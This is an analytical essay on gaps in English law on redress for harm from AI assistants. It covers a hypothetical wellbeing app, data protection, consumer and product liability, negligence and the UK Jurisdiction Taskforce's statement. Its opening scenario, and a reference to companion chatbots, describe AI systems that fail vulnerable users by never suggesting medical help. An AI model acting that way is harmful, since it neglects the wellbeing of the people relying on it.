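Suppose a woman with mild depression pays for a wellbeing app and talks to it every evening. Over several months she becomes seriously ill and stops seeing her friends. The app replies warmly throughout but never suggests that she see a doctor.

If the app were a medical device, its maker would have had to meet safety requirements before selling it. But it counts as one only if the maker intends it for a medical purpose, and Smakman thinks an app sold for "wellbeing or emotional support" is unlikely to qualify. The company can therefore do a lot to stay outside the rules by choosing its marketing carefully. If the app falls outside them, the user can't rely on a breach of those rules.

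A wider definition of a medical device would help her, but perhaps not the people at greatest risk. The parliamentary briefing *AI and mental healthcare* (Gardiner and Mutebi, 2025) distinguishes tools built for the NHS from less regulated wellbeing apps and from general-purpose apps that people use for their mental health although the makers never intended it. All the cases of severe harm in the research for the briefing came from general companion chatbots, which are even further from being covered by the medical device rules than her app is.

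**Data protection.** Her conversations contain data about her health, which the UK GDPR protects more strictly than most other data. Smakman says data rights would give her only general information about how the company processes her data. This slightly understates them, because a subject access request should also get her a record of what she told the app. The request probably wouldn't reveal why the app failed to respond to the warning signs, what the company knew about the risk or how it had tested for it. She could claim compensation for distress if the company had broken data protection law, but her claim would probably fail because failing to notice signs of illness is not obviously a misuse of data.

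A regulator may be able to do more than she can. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, Italy's data protection authority temporarily banned the companion app Replika over GDPR breaches and risks to children and vulnerable people. The UK GDPR has the same origins, so the ICO could perhaps take similar action, but that would depend on its resources and willingness, which AWO doubted in 2023.

Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, digital content that a consumer pays for must be of satisfactory quality, fit for its purpose and as described. She would have a good argument if the company had promised that the app would notice when she was in trouble. If it promised only a friendly listener, she may have received what she paid for. The usual remedies are a repair, a replacement or a partial refund, which would do little for her illness. She could also seek damages, but would have to prove that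 the app had caused the harm. These quality rights would generally not apply if the app had been free.

The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, published guidance on AI agents on 9 March 2026, three months after the analysis. SCL's *When AI Acts* summarises the guidance as "Consumer Law Applies, Full Stop". The guidance makes action against misleading marketing more likely, but does not settle what a wellbeing app must do for a user who becomes ill.

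The Consumer Protection Act 1987 looks more promising, because it makes producers liable for injuries from defective products even if they were not careless. But she would have to show that an app counts as a product and that it was less safe than people "generally are entitled to expect". When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, the barristers' chambers Outer Temple pointed out that this expectation is hard to judge for the first large-scale service of its kind.

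To succeed in **negligence**, she would have to prove that the company owed her a duty of care, that it fell below the standard of care, that this caused her loss, and that the law compensates that kind of loss. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* lists these elements and reports the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that negligence can in principle apply to AI.

Counsel's *Chatbots duty of care* raises the question of whether a company that offers an "intelligent assistant" owes its users a duty over careless statements. It also describes Moffatt v Air Canada, a Canadian case in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information from its chatbot and awarded the customer about 650 Canadian dollars. That case was comparatively simple because the chatbot had made a false statement about the airline's own fares, and the customer could show what it had cost him.

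Even if the company owes her a duty, a court would need a standard to judge it by. A court can compare a doctor with other competent doctors, but there is no established practice for wellbeing assistants, and the company will say it never offered therapy. She must then prove that a suggestion to see a doctor would have made a difference. Because she was already unwell, the company can argue she would have ignored the advice or become worse anyway. If she proves this, she can recover damages in negligence for a recognised psychiatric illness, but generally not for loneliness or dependence on the app.

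Her negligence claim is most likely to fail on the standard of care or on causation, though a sympathetic judge might find for her on both. But even a claim that might succeed is risky to bring, because she could have to pay the company's legal costs if she loses. If few people take that risk, the courts get few chances to set the standard, and the next claimant faces the same uncertainty.

### The limits of the scenarios

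Both analyses use imaginary people in scenarios chosen by the Institute, and each scenario assumes that AI has caused harm. This is a reasonable way to find gaps in the law, because lawyers can work through every available legal route before a real person has to. It can't show how common the harms are or how a judge would respond to real evidence. The Institute picked the 2025 scenarios because they were realistic and involved either vulnerable users or wide social effects, so they are not a representative sample of how people use assistants.

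The 2025 report's formal conclusion covers England and Wales, although Smakman and MLex both refer to UK law in their headlines. The difference matters more for negligence, where Scotland has its own law, than for the UK GDPR, which applies throughout the UK.

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, provides some support from outside the scenarios. After ten evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions, the committee found the law "patchy and confused", with gaps that would leave some people without redress. Its evidence included real examples, such as software that flagged workers for discipline without good reason. Its findings are not fully independent of the Institute's, since Birtwistle was one of its witnesses.

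### What changed between 2023 and 2025

In each scenario in the 2023 analysis, the person at risk was dealing with an employer, a lender or a government department that had chosen the AI. The main worry was that she would be treated unfairly without knowing it. One scenario, the benefits chatbot, already involved a foundation model. By 2025, companies were selling assistants directly to the public as companions, advisers and agents that could act on a user's behalf. The user now chooses the AI, often trusts it, and may be harmed by following its advice.

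In 2023 AWO's legal argument relied mainly on the UK GDPR, the Equality Act and sector rules, and it found that regulators were too weak to enforce the general laws reliably. More money and an ombudsman would have helped with much of that. The 2025 analysis also covers contract, consumer and human rights law, and more of the difficulty is in the rules themselves. A well-funded ombudsman could hear the depressed woman's complaint cheaply, but would still have to decide what her app should have done.

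This may be why the 2025 report did not include a list of reforms. The Institute planned to develop recommendations with others over the following months, and Smakman wrote that there were "no easy fixes". In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses of AI. It also wanted to stop powerful developers from passing liability on to the businesses that use their systems, a problem the Institute had raised in 2023.

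## The opposing view that existing English law can cope

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers supported by the Ministry of Justice, concluded that English law can already decide who should pay when AI causes harm. Sir Geoffrey Vos chaired it as Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales. AWO had asked whether people would get protection in practice, whereas the Taskforce asked who would be legally liable and on what basis.

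Six barristers wrote the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). One of them was Jacob Turner, whose book on robots and the law Naik had praised to the Joint Committee on Human Rights a year earlier. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, describes the statement's subject as "non-deliberate AI harms" in private law, which governs disputes between people or companies. The statement therefore does not cover blackmail with a deepfake or public law challenges to government decisions.

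The statement does not bind any court, but judges may well follow it. Whittaker writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts have widely cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. According to Bristows' *Can AI be sued?*, the Taskforce aimed to clarify the law rather than propose reforms. Its job also includes promoting English law to technology businesses, which gives it some reason to find that law adequate, but it still recorded several problems.

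### Why the Taskforce saw no need for a new regime

The Taskforce defined AI as "a technology that is autonomous". According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), it thought liability could be uncertain because the link between an AI system's inputs and outputs is unpredictable, its reasoning is opaque, and users have limited control over the results.

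A&O Shearman report that it considered these difficulties no greater than those the courts had dealt with in earlier technologies. Judges would start from precedent and extend it by analogy. Courts have extended the duty to take reasonable care from one activity to another in this way for almost a century. The duty depends on what a sensible person in the defendant's position would have done, so Parliament doesn't have to amend it whenever a new model comes out. A statute that defined AI by the technology of 2026 might soon need rewriting.

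An AI system cannot be liable, because it is not a legal person. This helps claimants, since a company can't escape responsibility by blaming its software. *Old Law, New Tech*, by the law firm Hausfeld, explains that liability will depend on who controlled the relevant risk and whose act or omission caused the harm.

### Contract and negligence

The Taskforce expects contracts to settle most questions of liability between businesses, which can divide the risk through warranties, indemnities and limits on damages. A consumer who pays for an AI assistant also has a contract, and if the assistant wastes his money in breach of it, he can claim the loss without proving that the company owed him a duty of care in negligence. But he didn't negotiate the terms, and they may limit what he can recover, subject to the rules on unfair terms.

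People without a useful contract will usually have to rely on negligence, where the Taskforce expected results to depend heavily on the facts. In its example, a radiologist owes a patient the same duty whether or not she uses AI to read a scan. The tool's developer may also owe a duty if it should have known that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to spot. An NHS trust could be liable for a fault in the tool even if it took every reasonable precaution, because a hospital remains responsible for some of its duties to patients no matter who carries out the work.

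This reasoning would help some users of AI assistants. A company that sells a wellbeing app knows its customers may be unhappy or unwell, so its position is similar to that of the scanning tool's maker. The Taskforce also thought a developer might be more likely to have assumed a duty of care if it had issued updates to reduce risks. That could discourage companies from fixing their products, but A&O Shearman think the risk of being sued for not fixing them is probably a stronger incentive.

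Foundation model developers are less exposed to liability. Their models have so many uses that a claimant may be unable to show that the harmful use was foreseeable. The Taskforce thought it "not impossible" that a developer could be liable for releasing a dangerous model without suitable safeguards, but expected such cases to be rare. It compared the developer to a knife manufacturer, who knows that some buyers will commit crimes. A&O Shearman doubt the comparison, because misuse of an AI model could do much more widespread damage.

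The foreseeability argument also seems weaker when the developer runs its own chatbot. Parliament's researchers reported in 2025 that people were using general-purpose apps for their mental health, so a company could hardly claim now that such use was unforeseeable.

If the model's developer is not liable, claims will tend to fall on the companies that build applications or use them to serve customers. A&O Shearman call these companies the "squeezed middle", because they may owe users compensation and be unable to recover it from the developer. The Ada Lovelace Institute raised the same concern in 2023.

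### Products and false statements

The Taskforce concluded that the Consumer Protection Act 1987, under which an injured person need not prove carelessness, generally covers AI only when it is part of a physical product. A defective self-driving car would be covered, but a wellbeing app probably would not. On this point, the Taskforce's reading supports the argument that users of assistants have less protection than buyers of ordinary goods. The Law Commission, which recommends law reforms, announced in July 2025 that it would review how the Act treats software. The EU had already revised its product liability rules in 2024 to cover software.

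The law on false statements is more useful to claimants. A business that presents a chatbot as speaking for it is likely to be responsible for the chatbot's statements. Hausfeld report that a German court in Hamm similarly held a company responsible for inaccurate statements by its website's chatbot. The developer of the underlying model is unlikely to count as the maker of such statements. A company has a better defence if it clearly warns users that the answers come from AI and that nobody has checked them.

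A legal centre that offers an assistant in its own name could therefore be liable for bad advice. Someone who gets the same advice from a general chatbot with a prominent disclaimer would have a weaker claim.

### Proving what the system caused

A claimant normally has to show that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's breach. If an AI system is opaque, nobody may be able to say what it would have done if the defendant had been more careful.

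The Taskforce thought the courts could deal with much of this difficulty. If a company failed to keep records, a judge could draw inferences against it or treat the claimant's evidence more generously. Experts could run simulations with different inputs or safeguards. The final statement also expands on "material contribution", according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). Under that test a breach can be one significant cause among several, which might help a user who was already ill.

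In exceptional cases the courts have gone further. In Fairchild v Glenhaven (2002), workers had been exposed to asbestos by more than one employer, and it was scientifically impossible to tell whose asbestos had caused their cancer. The House of Lords held that it was enough for an employer's breach to have materially increased the risk. Courts have not extended this approach beyond personal injury, though the Taskforce noted arguments that they should.

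These methods work best on questions about how an AI system behaves. A simulation could show that a safer wellbeing app would have told its user to see a doctor, but it could not show whether she would have gone.

The statement itself warns that "liability gaps" may emerge over causation when autonomous systems make decisions, according to the Law Gazette. It also acknowledges that courts might struggle to hold providers liable for highly autonomous agents unless tort law, which includes negligence, develops further. Pinsent Masons emphasise a different point in the statement, that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. These points are compatible because greater autonomy leaves fewer users to blame but also makes the system's behaviour harder to foresee.

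### The government and the regulators

The government has no immediate plan for a general AI law. On 6 December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that Britain could lose access to the most advanced AI models if it regulated them by law (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*). He also opposed a legal duty to have models independently tested before release. The government wants international agreement first, and hopes to use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure it (Business Quarter, 2026, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*).

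Reynolds was talking about controls on frontier models, and his argument applies less clearly to compensation. A rule that made it easier to sue over a defective app would not require anyone to get permission before releasing a model, though it could make selling one in Britain more expensive.

Ministers have not ruled out legislation. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). In October it proposed a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). Narayan (2026) also announced work on how government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm. He mentioned supporting the people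 affected, but not their rights to compensation.

For now the government relies on existing regulators, and the Competition and Markets Authority's guidance applies ordinary consumer law to AI agents. At least 13 regulators have some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, and none specialises in it. In February 2026, regulators told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that they needed more money and closer cooperation. AWO similarly found in 2023 that general regulators lacked the resources to protect people reliably.

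Another committee of MPs, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, went beyond extra funding and called for a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists "inadequate liability and redress mechanisms" among ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety.

### Having a claim and being able to bring it

The Taskforce's evidential tools mostly help someone who has already gone to court. Naik told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in July 2025 that disclosure of documents in litigation is "often very illuminating", because it can reveal who made which decisions about a system. But a person may need that information to judge whether suing is worthwhile.

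He put the cost of enforcing rights against a private company at "seven-figure sums", even without a claim for damages. He said legal aid is often available against the state, but a lot of power in the digital world is in private hands. He thought data protection rights were strong in theory but "hollow" if people could not enforce them. He did not expect the ICO to pursue every complaint to its conclusion.

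Naik's figure probably reflects the large, contested cases that AWO takes on. A consumer with a simple contract claim for up to £10,000 can usually use the small claims procedure, where the loser pays little of the winner's legal costs. People who bring personal injury claims, including claims for psychiatric illness, also have considerable protection from the other side's costs if they lose. The user of the wellbeing app would therefore face less risk than O'Carroll did, but she would still need someone to pay for lawyers and expert witnesses.

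Naik also gave compliance orders as an example of existing law working well. Such a court order requires an organisation to change how it uses someone's data, and O'Carroll had asked for one against Meta. It can be more useful than damages to a person who wants a system to stop doing something. Naik favoured making redress cheaper as well, perhaps through an ombudsman.

David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, who gave evidence alongside him, called it a scandal that existing data protection, intellectual property and competition rules had not been enforced against AI. If he is right, enforcing those rules could fix some of the shortfall in protection without new rights. Naik replied that accountability was harder to achieve than Leslie suggested.

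Others want to change the rules of proof. Ian Jeffery, the Law Society's chief executive, said "it needs to be easier to legally prove what caused AI harm", according to CMS's *Who pays when AI causes harm?* (2026). *Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights* recommends a "reverse burden of proof" for victims of algorithmic discrimination. Claimants would know before they sued that they had this advantage, whereas whether a court draws an inference from missing records depends on the judge and the facts.

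### Which losses the law recognises

Financial loss is the easiest kind to claim for, at least under a contract. It is harder to recover in negligence, where a person who loses money without suffering injury or property damage can usually recover it only if the defendant took on responsibility for protecting him from that loss, for example by giving advice it knew he would rely on. An investment assistant might meet this test, but its maker will probably have written into the terms that it does not give advice.

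A negligence claim for psychological harm still requires a recognised psychiatric illness. A user who has one is in a better position than a user who has only lost money, because a company can't use its terms to exclude liability for personal injury caused by its negligence.

Private law does not compensate people for a change in their political opinions. The flexibility of the common law is unlikely to help, because a judge would first have to decide that the claimant's new opinions were worse than the old ones. If the slow influence of AI companions on politics needs a legal response, it will have to come from rules on how companies design and sell the companions.

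### Waiting for the courts

The common law develops when people bring cases and judges decide them. 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) says that few cases on AI harm have yet reached the courts. The Taskforce's statement may speed up the law's development by giving judges an analysis to adopt. But people still have to bring cases, and a defendant who fears a bad precedent can settle, as Meta did with O'Carroll.

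Courts are also likely to look at industry guidance when they decide what reasonable care requires, but there is little guidance for AI legal tools. The Legal Services Board reports in *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services* that 58% of the existing standards it reviewed are non-binding guidance. These standards are weakest on identifying vulnerable people, directing them to specialist help and giving them a way to complain. Clearer standards would prevent some harm directly and make negligence claims easier to decide.

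Supporters of the existing law can reply that the prospect of paying damages makes companies careful before anyone is hurt. This is probably true of hospitals and law firms, which have insurers and also have professional reputations to protect. The argument is less convincing for a cheap app whose users rarely sue.

The Legal Services Board also surveyed 1,000 adults in England and Wales. They were optimistic about AI, with 70% expecting it to make legal services easier to use, but they wanted a guaranteed minimum level of accuracy, human oversight at all times and redress for any harm. They also expected a tool to get their informed consent before taking any step with consequences for them. Negligence law requires only reasonable care, and people usually rely on it after the tool has acted.
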